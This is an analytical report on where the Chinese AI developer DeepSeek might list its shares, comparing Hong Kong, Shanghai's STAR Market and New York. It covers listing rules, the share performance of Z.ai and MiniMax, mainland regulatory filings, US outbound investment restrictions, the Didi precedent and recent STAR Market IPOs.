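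Hong Kong has let founders keep extra votes since 2018, under Chapter 8A of its listing rules. The chapter originally required a market value of HK$40 billion, or HK$10 billion with revenue of HK$1 billion, and capped special shares at ten votes each. MiniMax, which is listed there, has such shares. The STAR Market sets the same cap, and Liang controls nearly all of DeepSeek's votes without special shares, so these rules give him no reason to prefer either market.

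Hong Kong lets some companies keep their prospectuses private for longer than Shanghai does. Since May 2025, specialist technology companies have been able to file confidentially, and the prospectus becomes public only after the exchange's listing committee has considered the application, usually a few weeks before trading. In Shanghai, pre-review keeps the prospectus private only until the formal application. But the 2025 scheme did not cover applicants using the ordinary revenue test, so DeepSeek would have had to choose between applying publicly with its 2026 accounts and waiting until mid-2027 to apply confidentially.

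The two markets also count public shareholders differently. In Hong Kong, shares that independent investors bought before the IPO can count toward the minimum public holding, if the company has converted them into listed shares. Z.ai could therefore sell new shares equal to only about 8.5% of the company, and Moonshot's reported target of $3 billion would be about 6% of its latest valuation.

DeepSeek would probably get little help from this rule. Liang manages the investors' partnerships, so the exchange would be unlikely to count their shares as public. Without a waiver, DeepSeek would have to sell close to 10% in Hong Kong, the same as in Shanghai.

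| | Hong Kong | STAR Market |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Allowed, under Chapter 18C or with revenue of HK$500 million | Allowed under four of the five listing standards |
| Founder votes | Up to ten per share | Up to ten per share |
| Confidentiality | Specialist technology companies can keep the application private until after the committee hearing | Pre-review is private, but the formal application is public |
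| Investors | International and local investors, plus eligible mainland investors through the trading link | Mainland funds and individuals who meet the entry threshold, plus some foreign institutions through the trading link |
| Currency | Hong Kong dollars, freely convertible | Yuan, subject to exchange controls |
| Speed | Up to about 40 working days of regulators' time for a complete application, plus a CSRC filing | Usually three months of tutoring, then three months of regulators' time |
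| Later share sales | The board can sell new shares within days under a yearly mandate from shareholders | Each sale normally needs SSE review and CSRC registration |

The times in the table leave out the weeks or months a company spends answering questions.

### How the AI listings went

In their Hong Kong IPOs, Z.ai raised about HK$4.35 billion ($560 million) and MiniMax about HK$4.8 billion ($620 million). Each amount is less than a tenth of the roughly $10 billion that DeepSeek would have to raise at its October valuation.

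| | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| IPO price | HK$116.2 | HK$165 |
| First-day close | HK$131.5 | HK$345 |
| Reported peak | HK$2,980 (June) | HK$1,330 (March) |
| Price on 27 November | HK$350.4 | HK$111.2 |
| Approximate market value on 27 November | HK$171 billion | HK$35 billion |

The November prices come from 每日经济新闻's *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%* (2026), a brief market update published shortly before the close. Zhipu and MiniMax shares had both risen more than 18% that day.

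Other records support Z.ai's peak share price, at least as a brief high, although it looks like a mistake at first because it is more than 25 times the IPO price. Feng (2026), in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*, reported that the company's market value passed HK$1 trillion on 22 June. Z.ai had about 450 million shares, so each must have cost at least about HK$2,200. By 8 July the price had fallen to HK$1,825, according to the company's announcement to the exchange.

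Very few of those shares were available to buy. The IPO had added about 37 million, and mainland company law bars earlier shareholders from selling for a year after a listing. Li (2026), in *Z.ai's HK$1tn rally tests China AI boom*, asked whether investors were pricing in a real change in technology or a "thin-float" fever. When buyers compete for a small fraction of a company's shares, the price they pay is used to value all of them, including those that nobody can sell.

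The best source for Z.AI Co., Ltd.'s November market value is the monthly return it filed with the exchange, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), which lists 263.1 million Hong Kong shares and 224.5 million unlisted ones. Multiplying only the listed shares by the price would give HK$92 billion and leave out almost half of the company's shares.

MiniMax's market value is less certain. Particle.news' *MiniMax Begins Preparations for Shanghai Star Market Listing*, an aggregated report from earlier in the year, valued the company at HK$264 billion when its shares cost about HK$840, which implies about 314 million shares. If that number has not changed, MiniMax was worth about HK$35 billion on 27 November. But about HK$14 billion of its shares changed hands on 4 December alone, which is implausibly high for a company of that size, so it may have issued more shares since the report.

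证券时报's *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署* describes MiniMax's close of HK$87.40 on 25 November as its lowest since listing. It attributes the fall to lock-ups ending, larger losses, tougher competition and a shortage of computing power. It does not mention a share split, which could also have lowered the price without any loss to shareholders. On these figures, the shares had lost 93% from their March peak and stood 47% below the IPO price.

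Daily headlines can mislead too. 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026) reported that MiniMax's shares rose 48% and Z.ai's 20% on the morning of 4 December, after MiniMax released its M4 model. By the midday break, MiniMax's gain had shrunk to 27%, and Z.ai's shares had at one point been down for the day.

### Raising money again

Z.ai moved to sell new shares while its share price was still high. A six-month lock-up from its IPO ended on 8 July, according to The Business Times' *Zhipu said to weigh multibillion-dollar share sale in Hong Kong* (2026). The next morning Z.ai announced a placement, which is a sale of new shares to a small group of chosen investors.

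Z.ai offered up to 19.78 million shares at HK$1,588 each, 13% below the previous close, to raise HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion). That was seven times what it had raised in its IPO, for about half as many shares. Expenses came to only about HK$35 million, according to the figures in *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所. Z.ai's shares rose, according to Cao's *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (2026), although a placement often pushes the price down because it adds shares at a discount.

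Z.ai could not have moved so quickly on the STAR Market. Each new share issue there has to be reviewed, and under CSRC guidance from 2023, a listed company is normally expected to wait 18 months after its last fundraising, or six if it has used the earlier money as planned. By the time a STAR Market company had permission, it might no longer have been able to sell shares at a price like Z.ai's in early July.

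Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) put Z.AI's shares at HK$1,230 on 1 September. Anyone who bought at HK$1,588 and held until 27 November had lost 78%.

Hong Kong also made it easy for Z.ai to borrow at the top of the market. It raised 20.14 billion yuan by selling convertible bonds due in 2027, which pay no interest but can be exchanged for shares at HK$892.5 each. If the shares cost HK$1,200, a holder makes a profit of HK$307.5 on each HK$892.5 of debt exchanged. At HK$350, the holder would lose more than half the money by exchanging, and will want cash instead. Unless the share price recovers strongly, Z.ai will have to repay almost all of this debt.

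DeepSeek needs this speed less than Z.ai did, because it raised 156 billion yuan privately before listing. But if it builds its planned data centers, it will probably raise money from investors several more times, and Shanghai's slower procedure will matter more then.

### Different investors, different money

*Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, a Fortune newsletter (Gordon, 2026), describes a trade-off between access to mainland and foreign investors. Shanghai and Shenzhen give a company access to mainland savings, especially those of individuals, but only limited access to foreign funds. Hong Kong has a highly international investor base, but raising mainland money there is harder.

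Mainland investors can buy shares in Hong Kong through the same trading link that lets foreign institutions buy STAR Market shares. Individuals need 500,000 yuan in their accounts to use it, as they do to trade on the STAR Market. Over three trading days in mid-November, mainland investors bought HK$596 million more of MiniMax's shares through the link than they sold, according to Securities Times (证券时报), while the price fell by more than 20%. But the link covers only existing shares, so mainland individuals cannot use it to subscribe to a Hong Kong IPO and put money directly into the company, as they could with a Shanghai listing.

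Hong Kong and the STAR Market can both absorb a very large offering. The memory chip maker CXMT raised about $8 billion on the STAR Market in July 2026. That month, Zhongji Innolight, a Shenzhen-listed maker of optical equipment for data centers, planned to raise about the same amount in Hong Kong.

A Hong Kong listing would give DeepSeek money that it could freely convert into dollars, which a company needs to rent servers abroad, buy foreign companies or pay staff overseas. But most of DeepSeek's known plans, including its data center in Inner Mongolia, require yuan, and it already has some paying customers abroad. If it raised Hong Kong dollars, it would have to convert most of them into yuan and register the transfer with the mainland's foreign exchange authorities. Foreign shareholders and a foreign profile may be worth more to Moonshot, which reportedly wants to share revenue with Amazon,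 Microsoft and Google.

DeepSeek's October investors might also have preferred Hong Kong because the legal restrictions on selling their shares would probably last about a year there, compared with up to three years in Shanghai. But Liang set the terms of their investment, so their preference is unlikely to have decided the venue.

### Would Shanghai pay a higher price?

Many mainland companies list shares both on the mainland, where they trade in yuan and are called A-shares, and in Hong Kong, where they are called H-shares. Both give the same right to the company's profits, but investors cannot convert one into the other, so nobody can close a price gap by buying shares in the cheaper market and delivering them in the more expensive one.

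The usual measure of the price gap between A-shares and H-shares is the Hang Seng Stock Connect China AH Premium Index. It is 100 when the two cost the same on average after currency conversion. An H-share at HK$100 costs about 86 yuan, so at an index of 120 the matching A-share costs about 103 yuan. The index was above 150 in early 2024 and mostly between 115 and 130 in the second half of 2025, so mainland investors were still paying more, but by much less.

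Suppose Shanghai investors valued DeepSeek 20% higher than Hong Kong investors did before the IPO, at 720 billion yuan rather than 600 billion. For a tenth of the enlarged company, Hong Kong investors would pay about 67 billion yuan and Shanghai investors 80 billion. DeepSeek would raise about 13 billion yuan more in Shanghai, and Liang would own the same share of the company either way.

The index is poor evidence that this would happen, because it covers established companies, many of them banks, insurers and energy producers. Investors value a fast-growing technology company differently, and some prefer the H-shares. CATL, one of DeepSeek's investors, listed in Hong Kong in May 2025, and its shares there have often cost more than its shares in Shenzhen.

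Z.ai and MiniMax, the two listed model developers, are a more direct comparison. In October, private investors valued DeepSeek at more than four times what Z.ai was worth in late November. If DeepSeek listed alongside them in Hong Kong, fund managers would ask why it deserved so much more. Mainland investors can look up the same prices, but fewer of them hold the two companies' shares or have lost money on them.

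DeepSeek first turned to the mainland before Hong Kong's slump, so the slump cannot explain that choice. When Bloomberg reported the plan in mid-July, Z.ai had just sold HK$31.4 billion of shares, and Hong Kong looked like an excellent place to list an AI company. The later fall may have made Liang less inclined to reconsider.

### Why DeepSeek could go straight to Shanghai

DeepSeek is a mainland company, and its investors paid in yuan. Apart from converting to a joint-stock company, it does not have to restructure before listing in Shanghai.

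Moonshot, like many Chinese internet companies, began with an offshore parent that could take dollars from international funds. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses, so such a parent usually controls the mainland business through contracts instead of owning it outright. The contracts give the parent the profits and the power to make decisions. Lawyers call this a variable interest entity (VIE) structure.

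To move such a company onshore, its owners have to cancel the contracts and make a mainland company the parent. Each offshore investor swaps its shares for shares in the mainland company or sells them. The parties must agree on a price, pay any tax and register foreign holdings with the authorities. A dollar fund may also give up rights that offshore law allowed, such as getting its money back first in a sale. With dozens of investors, this can take many months.

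According to DoNews's summary of a South China Morning Post story, Moonshot told its shareholders in May that it would unwind its offshore structure, but it had not finished by September. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* links the move onshore to new measures by Chinese regulators. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) describes the move as a regulatory condition for the filing.

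Moonshot was also bringing in several state-backed investors in the hope of winning approval for its Hong Kong listing, according to a Financial Times report cited in *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构* (杨, 2026).

| | DeepSeek | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Original parent | Mainland company | Offshore company |
| Outside money before 2026 | None | Chinese and international funds |
| Latest reported valuation | About $92 billion (October) | About $50 billion (September) |
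| First choice of market | Shanghai | Hong Kong |
| Change needed before listing | Convert to a joint-stock company | Replace the offshore parent |

A company with an offshore parent can also list on the STAR Market directly, but under special rules. If it has not listed elsewhere, it needs an expected market value of 10 billion yuan, or 5 billion with revenue of 500 million. It also needs fast-growing revenue and leading technology of its own. Moonshot would easily meet the market-value test. Moving onshore will also let it use Shanghai's ordinary standards.

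DeepSeek's corporate structure made a Shanghai listing simple, but it did not rule out Hong Kong. Z.ai, also a mainland company, listed H-shares there without creating an offshore parent, and Liang could have done the same. The structure explains why DeepSeek could list in Shanghai with less work than Moonshot, but not why it preferred Shanghai.

### The CSRC also decides on Hong Kong listings

DeepSeek would still have had to deal with the mainland regulator, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), if it had listed in Hong Kong. CSRC rules in force since March 2023 require a mainland business listing outside the mainland to file with the commission within three working days of applying to the exchange. The rules cover both mainland companies that sell H-shares and offshore parent companies whose business is mostly on the mainland.

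The CSRC has 20 working days to process a filing once it has all the documents, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. It can also consult other ministries. The company cannot go ahead with its IPO until the filing process is finished. It cannot list if the authorities decide that the listing could endanger national security, and it must also comply with China's laws on data and foreign investment.

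Legally this is a filing, but the CSRC can stop a listing by not completing it. Gordon calls it approval and considers it potentially "dicey" for companies in strategic technologies. An AI developer that the state wants to keep mainly in Chinese hands might wait a long time. The rules are lighter once a company has listed. If it sells more shares in the same market, it has to file only within three working days after completing the sale, so Z.ai could announce its placement without first getting a decision from the CSRC.

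The filing requirement reduces one of Hong Kong's apparent advantages, because DeepSeek would have had to answer questions from both the Hong Kong exchange and the CSRC, including some about data, foreign shareholders and national security that matter less in a Shanghai IPO. But the SSE's review of the business is more demanding than the CSRC's filing.

### Listing in both markets

Z.ai and MiniMax are trying to get the benefits of both markets. By June 2026, Z.ai had said it also aimed to issue shares in Shanghai, The Business Times reported. MiniMax signed an agreement with CITIC Securities to prepare a sale of yuan shares, which market participants expected to take place on the STAR Market, according to Particle.news. CITIC may therefore be preparing listings for DeepSeek and a direct competitor at the same time. Securities firms often work for rivals, but they have to keep the teams and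 their information separate.

The two companies would list in Shanghai under different rules. Z.ai is a mainland company and had 724 million yuan of revenue in 2025, so it could use the fourth listing standard without relying on Guideline No. 10. MiniMax has a parent in the Cayman Islands and already trades in Hong Kong. CSRC rules from 2020 require such a company to have a market value of at least 200 billion yuan, or at least 20 billion if it has its own internationally leading technology and a strong position in its industry.

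MiniMax exceeded the higher threshold when it was worth HK$264 billion, about 226 billion yuan. At HK$35 billion, about 30 billion yuan, it would have to use the lower one. The CSRC averages market value over the 120 trading days before an application, so a short slump lowers the average less than a long one. If the share price stays near its November level, MiniMax could come close to the minimum.

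Moonshot has considered the same combination. One source told the South China Morning Post that the company had talked to investors about listing on the mainland after Hong Kong, and another said the company might aim for the STAR Market. The sources said possible reasons included weak AI share prices and the number of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) adds another possible reason, the company's need for cash.

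Other companies have listed on the mainland first and in Hong Kong later. Luxshare, an Apple supplier already listed in Shenzhen, raised $3.1 billion in Hong Kong in July 2026. DeepSeek could do the same. Under Hong Kong's current rules for companies with A-shares, it could list H-shares worth as little as HK$3 billion, a tiny part of a company its size. It would still need to file with the CSRC, and two listings would mean two sets of disclosure rules and two groups of shareholders.

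DeepSeek can put off the decision about foreign investors by starting in Shanghai. If it later needs dollars, or wants to sell shares faster than the STAR Market allows, it can apply to list in Hong Kong with audited accounts and a public share price. If it started in Hong Kong, it would have to persuade the CSRC to accept foreign shareholders before it could raise any money.

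## Could DeepSeek have listed in the United States?

Until Hong Kong and Shanghai relaxed their rules in 2018 and 2019, young Chinese technology companies usually listed in New York. Pinduoduo, an online marketplace founded in 2015, lost 525 million yuan in 2017 and raised $1.6 billion on Nasdaq in July 2018. Its founder, Colin Huang, kept 46.8% of the shares but 89.8% of the votes, because each of his shares carried ten votes. American investors could also fund very large offerings. Alibaba raised $25 billion in New York in 2014, then the world's largest IPO.

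DeepSeek would meet Nasdaq's financial requirements today. One of the exchange's listing standards requires a market value of $160 million, assets of $80 million and equity of $55 million, with no minimum revenue or profit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews a company's disclosures but does not judge whether it deserves to list.

DeepSeek could also have sold a much smaller stake on Nasdaq, which has no equivalent of the STAR Market's 10% minimum. Selling 3% at the October valuation would have raised about $2.8 billion, which might suit a company that already has enough cash for several years.

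### What Americans may buy

Since 2 January 2025, the US Treasury's outbound investment rules have restricted American investment in Chinese AI. Americans must report some investments and may not make others. The Treasury does not review each deal in advance, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), so investors must work out themselves which rule applies.

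Whether an American fund can legally buy private shares in a Chinese AI developer depends on what the company's models are for and how much computing went into training them. The fund must report the investment if the company has trained a model with more than 10²³ calculations, and the investment is illegal above 10²⁵. It is also illegal if any model is intended for military or mass surveillance use, regardless of size. DeepSeek's V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. On V3 alone, an American fund could have bought private shares in DeepSeek and reported the purchase, but a model trained with a little over three times as much computing would have made the purchase illegal.

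In December 2025 Congress wrote the program into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed new rules under the act that would forbid investment in Chinese developers of any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to how fast the technology was advancing, which had made any single computing threshold a poor test of how advanced a model is. The act requires final rules by 13 March 2027. The current rules stay in force until then, and the new ones would not apply retroactively, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

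Neither the present rules nor the October proposal would stop Americans from buying DeepSeek's shares on an exchange. The present rules exempt publicly traded securities, and the law firm Pillsbury says the COINS Act keeps that exemption. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the proposal would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases.

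The exemption applies only if the investor gets no more than the standard protections of a minority shareholder. This used to be a problem for Chinese companies because Chinese law lets fairly small shareholders propose candidates for the board. The Treasury at first treated some of these rights as exceeding the standard protections, according to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2026). It changed its position on 23 December 2025, so a right to propose directors no longer disqualifies an investor if all similar shareholders have it, but a right to appoint one still does.

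The same Treasury guidance allows an American investor to sign an agreement before an IPO to buy shares, provided that "at the time of such acquisition the equity interest is publicly traded", as quoted in Simpson Thacher's *New Treasury Guidance Clarifies Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Rule* (2026). A pension fund could therefore sign up for DeepSeek shares before the listing, but the exemption would cover the purchase only if the fund received them after trading began.

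| What an American does | Present rules | After the new rules take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Buys unlisted DeepSeek shares | Must report it, or may not do it, depending on the models | Forbidden, if the Treasury adopts its proposal |
| Signs up for IPO shares and receives them after trading begins | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Buys the shares on an exchange | Allowed | Allowed |
| Underwrites the IPO and takes shares before trading begins | Not exempt | Exempt under the COINS Act |

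The last row matters because American banks lead most large IPOs in New York, and an underwriter usually buys the new shares and resells them. The COINS Act exempts an underwriter's temporary purchase, but White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes* points out that the act's changes depend on new Treasury rules. Until the Treasury issues them, the banks would have to arrange the sale so that they received no shares before trading began. The maximum civil penalty for a violation is twice the value of the transaction.

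These rules are a weaker reason to avoid New York than they seem, because they apply to Americans wherever the company lists. An American fund buying DeepSeek's IPO shares in Shanghai or Hong Kong would also have to follow them. The rules mostly block private investment, so a public listing is the simplest legal way for DeepSeek to raise money from American investors.

### Audits and exchange rules

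The SEC can remove Chinese companies from American markets altogether under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. Every company listed in the United States needs an auditor that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, can inspect. China had long refused to let the board see the working papers of auditors on the mainland. Under the act, the SEC must ban trading in a company's shares if the board has been unable to inspect its auditor for two years in a row. The limit was three years until Congress shortened it in December 2022.

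The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and that December the PCAOB announced that it had gained full access to auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong. This ended the threat to delist about 200 companies, but the act remains in force. If China withdrew its cooperation in 2027 and the board determined that it lacked full access for that year and the next, DeepSeek's shares could be barred from trading in the United States in 2029.

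Opening DeepSeek's audit to American inspectors would be awkward because the working papers would probably include contracts for chips and data centers, and perhaps contracts with government customers. Two weeks before the 2022 agreement, five large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. One was China Life, which has since invested in DeepSeek. The companies cited cost and low trading volumes, but many observers concluded that Beijing did not want foreigners inspecting the most sensitive companies.

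Nasdaq's recent rules are much less of an obstacle. In September 2025 it proposed requiring companies that operate mainly in China to raise at least $25 million in an IPO, after a series of tiny Chinese offerings whose prices soared and collapsed. DeepSeek would raise many times that amount. Nasdaq can now also refuse a company that meets every numerical test if its shares look easy to manipulate, and it can consider whether American shareholders could enforce their rights in the company's home country. Enforcement is a harder issue for any mainland company, but the rule is aimed at small ones.

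### American measures against DeepSeek

No American measure against DeepSeek known by early December 2026 would have stopped it from listing. Several states and federal agencies banned its app from official devices in early 2025. The defense act that contains the COINS Act also orders the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's AI off its systems. These measures restrict who may use DeepSeek's products and do not mention its shares.

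A more serious step has been pending since 2025, when a committee of several departments approved adding DeepSeek, CXMT and other Chinese companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, according to a Reuters story relayed in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). American suppliers need a license to send goods, software or technology to a listed company, and the government usually refuses. The Trump administration held back the additions to avoid friction with Beijing, as *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) also reports. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Reuters that the department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. As of early December 2026, it had apparently not added DeepSeek.

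The Entity List controls exports, and Americans may still trade the shares of a company on it. Adding DeepSeek would affect private investors, because the present outbound rules prohibit any otherwise reportable investment in a company on the list. It would also make American banks and lawyers wary. CXMT was waiting for the same decision when it held its Shanghai IPO, a month after Reuters published the story, so a pending American blacklisting does not prevent a very large offering there.

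Another American list, the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies, does forbid share trading. Americans may not buy the publicly traded securities of companies on it, and the COINS Act now requires them to sell any they already hold, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). An earlier version of this ban forced the New York Stock Exchange to remove China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom in January 2021. China Mobile, which had traded there since 1997, later became one of DeepSeek's October investors, so at least one DeepSeek shareholder has already lost a New York listing this way.

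DeepSeek does not appear to be on that list, but American officials have accused it of conduct that could put it there. In June 2025 a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around chip export controls. Nvidia responded that, as far as it could tell, DeepSeek had used lawfully obtained chips.

This dispute would have made an American prospectus dangerous for DeepSeek, which would have had to describe its computing equipment and the legal risks attached to it. If it had restricted chips, disclosing them could have led to export-control charges, and omitting them could have led to an SEC fraud case and shareholder lawsuits. Even if it had none, it would have had to prove this to underwriters, who could be sued themselves. The SSE can also ask where the chips came from, but it has no reason to enforce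 American export law.

### China's review of foreign listings

To list in the United States, DeepSeek would have needed clearance from China's cyberspace regulator as well as the CSRC filing that a Hong Kong listing also requires. Under the Cybersecurity Review Measures, in force since February 2022, an online platform that holds personal information on more than one million users must apply for a review before it lists in a foreign country. DeepSeek far exceeds that threshold. The data firm QuestMobile counted more than 30 million users of DeepSeek's app on a single day in February 2025.

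The rule makes listing in New York harder than listing in Hong Kong because it refers to listings in foreign countries (*guowai*), and Chinese law does not treat Hong Kong as one. A company listing in Hong Kong does not automatically have to apply for a review, but the authorities can still open one if they see a security risk.

The Cybersecurity Review Office has 10 working days to decide whether a case needs a review. The initial review takes up to 30 working days, or 45 for a complicated case, and other ministries then have 15 to respond. If they disagree, a special procedure normally adds 90 working days. A straightforward case could take less than three months and a disputed one most of a year. Among other things, the reviewers consider whether a foreign government could influence, control or misuse the company's data after a listing. People ask chatbots about their work, health and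 families, and DeepSeek's customers include Chinese businesses, so the reviewers could easily find such a risk if they wanted to.

The CSRC's rules bar listings on national security grounds in New York as well as Hong Kong, but they do not define what counts as a danger to national security. This bar is the closest either country's law comes to an outright ban, but it applies only after the authorities have found that a particular company's listing poses such a danger.

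### What happened to Didi

China introduced the million-user rule because of Didi, its largest ride-hailing company. Didi had 377 million yearly users in China and detailed records of where they traveled. It listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion at $14 a share. No Chinese rule then required a company like Didi to get clearance before listing. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the cyberspace regulator had suggested a delay but not ordered one.

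Two days after the listing, the regulator opened a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from registering new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Less than a week later it published the draft of the million-user rule. The SEC responded by holding up new Chinese IPOs that summer until the companies disclosed more about their legal risks in China.

Didi announced in December 2021 that it would leave New York. It had planned to move to Hong Kong but had to postpone because the review was still open. Shareholders approved the delisting in May 2022 anyway, because Didi had told them it could not finish the review or restore its apps while it remained listed in New York. On its last day of trading, 10 June, the shares closed at $2.29, 84% below the IPO price. In July the regulator fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws, and new users could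 not register until January 2023.

A $10,000 investment in Didi's IPO was worth about $1,640 on the last day of trading. Didi had satisfied the SEC and the exchange and had broken no published Chinese rule by listing, but it had gone ahead without the Chinese regulator's clear support. DeepSeek would need that support just as much, since its app also depends on Chinese app stores and its models depend on regulatory filings in China.

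### Chinese companies that still went to New York

The best evidence that DeepSeek could have listed in the United States is that two other AI companies did. WeRide and Pony.ai, which develop self-driving cars, listed on Nasdaq in October and November 2024. Both were losing money and went through the CSRC's filing process. Their vehicles record streets and passengers in Chinese cities, so their data is about as sensitive as a chatbot's.

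Other companies followed in 2025. Ascentage Pharma, a cancer drug developer in Suzhou, raised about $126 million on Nasdaq in January. The tea chain Chagee, which had about 177 million registered members, raised $411 million there in April, so holding a lot of personal data does not rule out approval. A US congressional commission counted 286 Chinese companies on the main American exchanges in March 2025.

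These cases show that China has no general ban, but DeepSeek differs from all of them. WeRide and Pony.ai had offshore parents and American investors years before they listed. DeepSeek has no offshore parent, so it would have had to sell shares abroad directly, which few private mainland companies do in New York, or create the kind of structure that Moonshot was taking apart. The offerings were also small. Pony.ai raised $260 million in its U.S. offering and about $860 million when it added a Hong Kong listing a year later.

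Relations have worsened since then. Three days after the Treasury's October proposal, Xinhua reported that China's commerce ministry had expressed "grave concern" and reserved the right to respond (闫, 2026, *China voices firm opposition to US proposal to expand outbound investment curbs*). Chinese officials would have found it hard to approve a New York listing for the country's best-known AI developer while the American government was trying to cut off investment in such companies.

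A US listing was therefore legally possible but very probably blocked in practice, mainly by China. American law allowed public shareholders to invest. DeepSeek would have needed a cybersecurity clearance and a completed CSRC filing, and Chinese officials had broad grounds to withhold either. This is an inference, because no report says DeepSeek asked for permission or was refused it. Liang may never have seriously considered New York. Even with Chinese approval, a US listing would have been a large risk, because the US government could have forced his American shareholders to sell with a single decision.

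## How have similar companies fared in Shanghai, and what does the venue cost?

Four technology companies that listed on the STAR Market between December 2025 and August 2026 are the best guide to what DeepSeek could expect there. Moore Threads and MetaX design graphics processors for training and running AI models, CXMT makes memory chips, and Unitree makes humanoid robots. None of them mainly develops large models, so the comparison is imperfect.

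| | Moore Threads | MetaX | CXMT | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application accepted | 30 June 2025 | 30 June 2025 | 30 December 2025 | 20 March 2026 |
| Approved by SSE committee | 26 September 2025 | 24 October 2025 | By 27 May 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
| Trading began | 5 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 19 August 2026 |
| Acceptance to trading | 158 days | 170 days | 209 days | 152 days |
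| Money raised | 8.0 billion yuan | 4.2 billion yuan | 57.9 billion yuan, later 66.6 billion | 6.1 billion yuan |
| IPO price | 114.28 yuan | 104.66 yuan | 8.66 yuan | 150.80 yuan |
| First-day close | 600.50 yuan (+425%) | 829.90 yuan (+693%) | 49.00 yuan (+466%) | 845.00 yuan (+460%) |
| Latest price found | 272.57 yuan (4 December) | 359.80 yuan (20 November) | 39.30 yuan (4 December) | 747.12 yuan (midday, 1 December) |
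| Change since first-day close | −55% | −57% | −20% | −12% |

At the latest prices, all four companies' shares were still worth more than twice their IPO price, but less than at the close of their first day of trading. The prices come from the financial news service 第一财经 for Moore Threads, 中国经济网's *沐曦股份跌12.25% 永盈基金为第一大流通股东* (2026) for MetaX, 每日经济新闻 for CXMT and 东方财富网 for Unitree.

### How fast was the process?

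All four companies went from acceptance to trading in five to seven months. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) calls Unitree's 73 days from acceptance to committee approval a record. That was fast by recent standards, but the chipmaker SMIC took only 18 days in June 2020 and was trading within seven weeks. Unlike DeepSeek, SMIC already had a Hong Kong listing and years of public accounts.

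CXMT took the longest, although its auditor, Deloitte, says it was the first company to use pre-review. The SSE had already questioned it privately before the 209 days began. Unitree also went through pre-review and was the fastest of the four, so these two cases are weak evidence of whether the procedure saves time.

Unitree's paperwork is the closest match for DeepSeek's. Unitree is also based in Hangzhou, and CITIC Securities tutored it for about four months in 2025. If DeepSeek applied in early March 2027 and moved at the pace of these four companies, its shares would start trading between early August and the end of September.

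### Could the market absorb DeepSeek?

CXMT's IPO is the only recent one as large as DeepSeek's would have to be. China Daily's *Chinese chipmaker sets Shanghai IPO price* (2026) reported that CXMT offered about 10% of its enlarged share capital at a price that valued the company at 579.2 billion yuan. Private investors valued DeepSeek at 615.5 billion yuan in October. A 10% sale would raise 55.6 billion to 68.4 billion yuan, depending on DeepSeek's valuation before the IPO.

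CXMT's underwriters also had an over-allotment option, which let them sell up to 15% more shares if demand was strong. They used all of it and sold another 1 billion shares, according to 财联社's *长鑫科技，市值再度站上4万亿元* (2026). That brought the total raised to 66.6 billion yuan, more than twice the 29.5 billion CXMT had planned.

CXMT's listing drew money out of other shares and pulled down the main Chinese indexes, according to Caixin's *Chipmaker CXMT Surges Over 470% in Debut* (2026). Mainland IPOs raised 230.7 billion yuan between January and 2 December 2026, and CXMT accounted for 28.9% of that, according to 中财网's *2300亿元IPO“少而大” A股募资逻辑切换* (2026). An offering of 68.4 billion yuan would exceed the total raised by all mainland IPOs in 2024.

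Investors also had a better reason to buy CXMT's shares than they would have for DeepSeek's. CXMT made a profit of 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. The IPO price valued the company at less than four times its annualized profit, although the price looked high against the previous year's earnings. DeepSeek loses money, and its October valuation is about 90 times Sacra's September estimate of its annualized revenue.

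Loss-making companies have raised much less in Shanghai. DeepSeek would have to raise more than eight times as much as Moore Threads, which was unprofitable when it listed. BeiGene, the cancer drug company, was also losing money when it raised about 22.2 billion yuan on the STAR Market in December 2021, and its shares fell 16% on the first day. The market could probably absorb DeepSeek's IPO because the company is famous and many investors want AI shares, but CXMT's success does not guarantee this.

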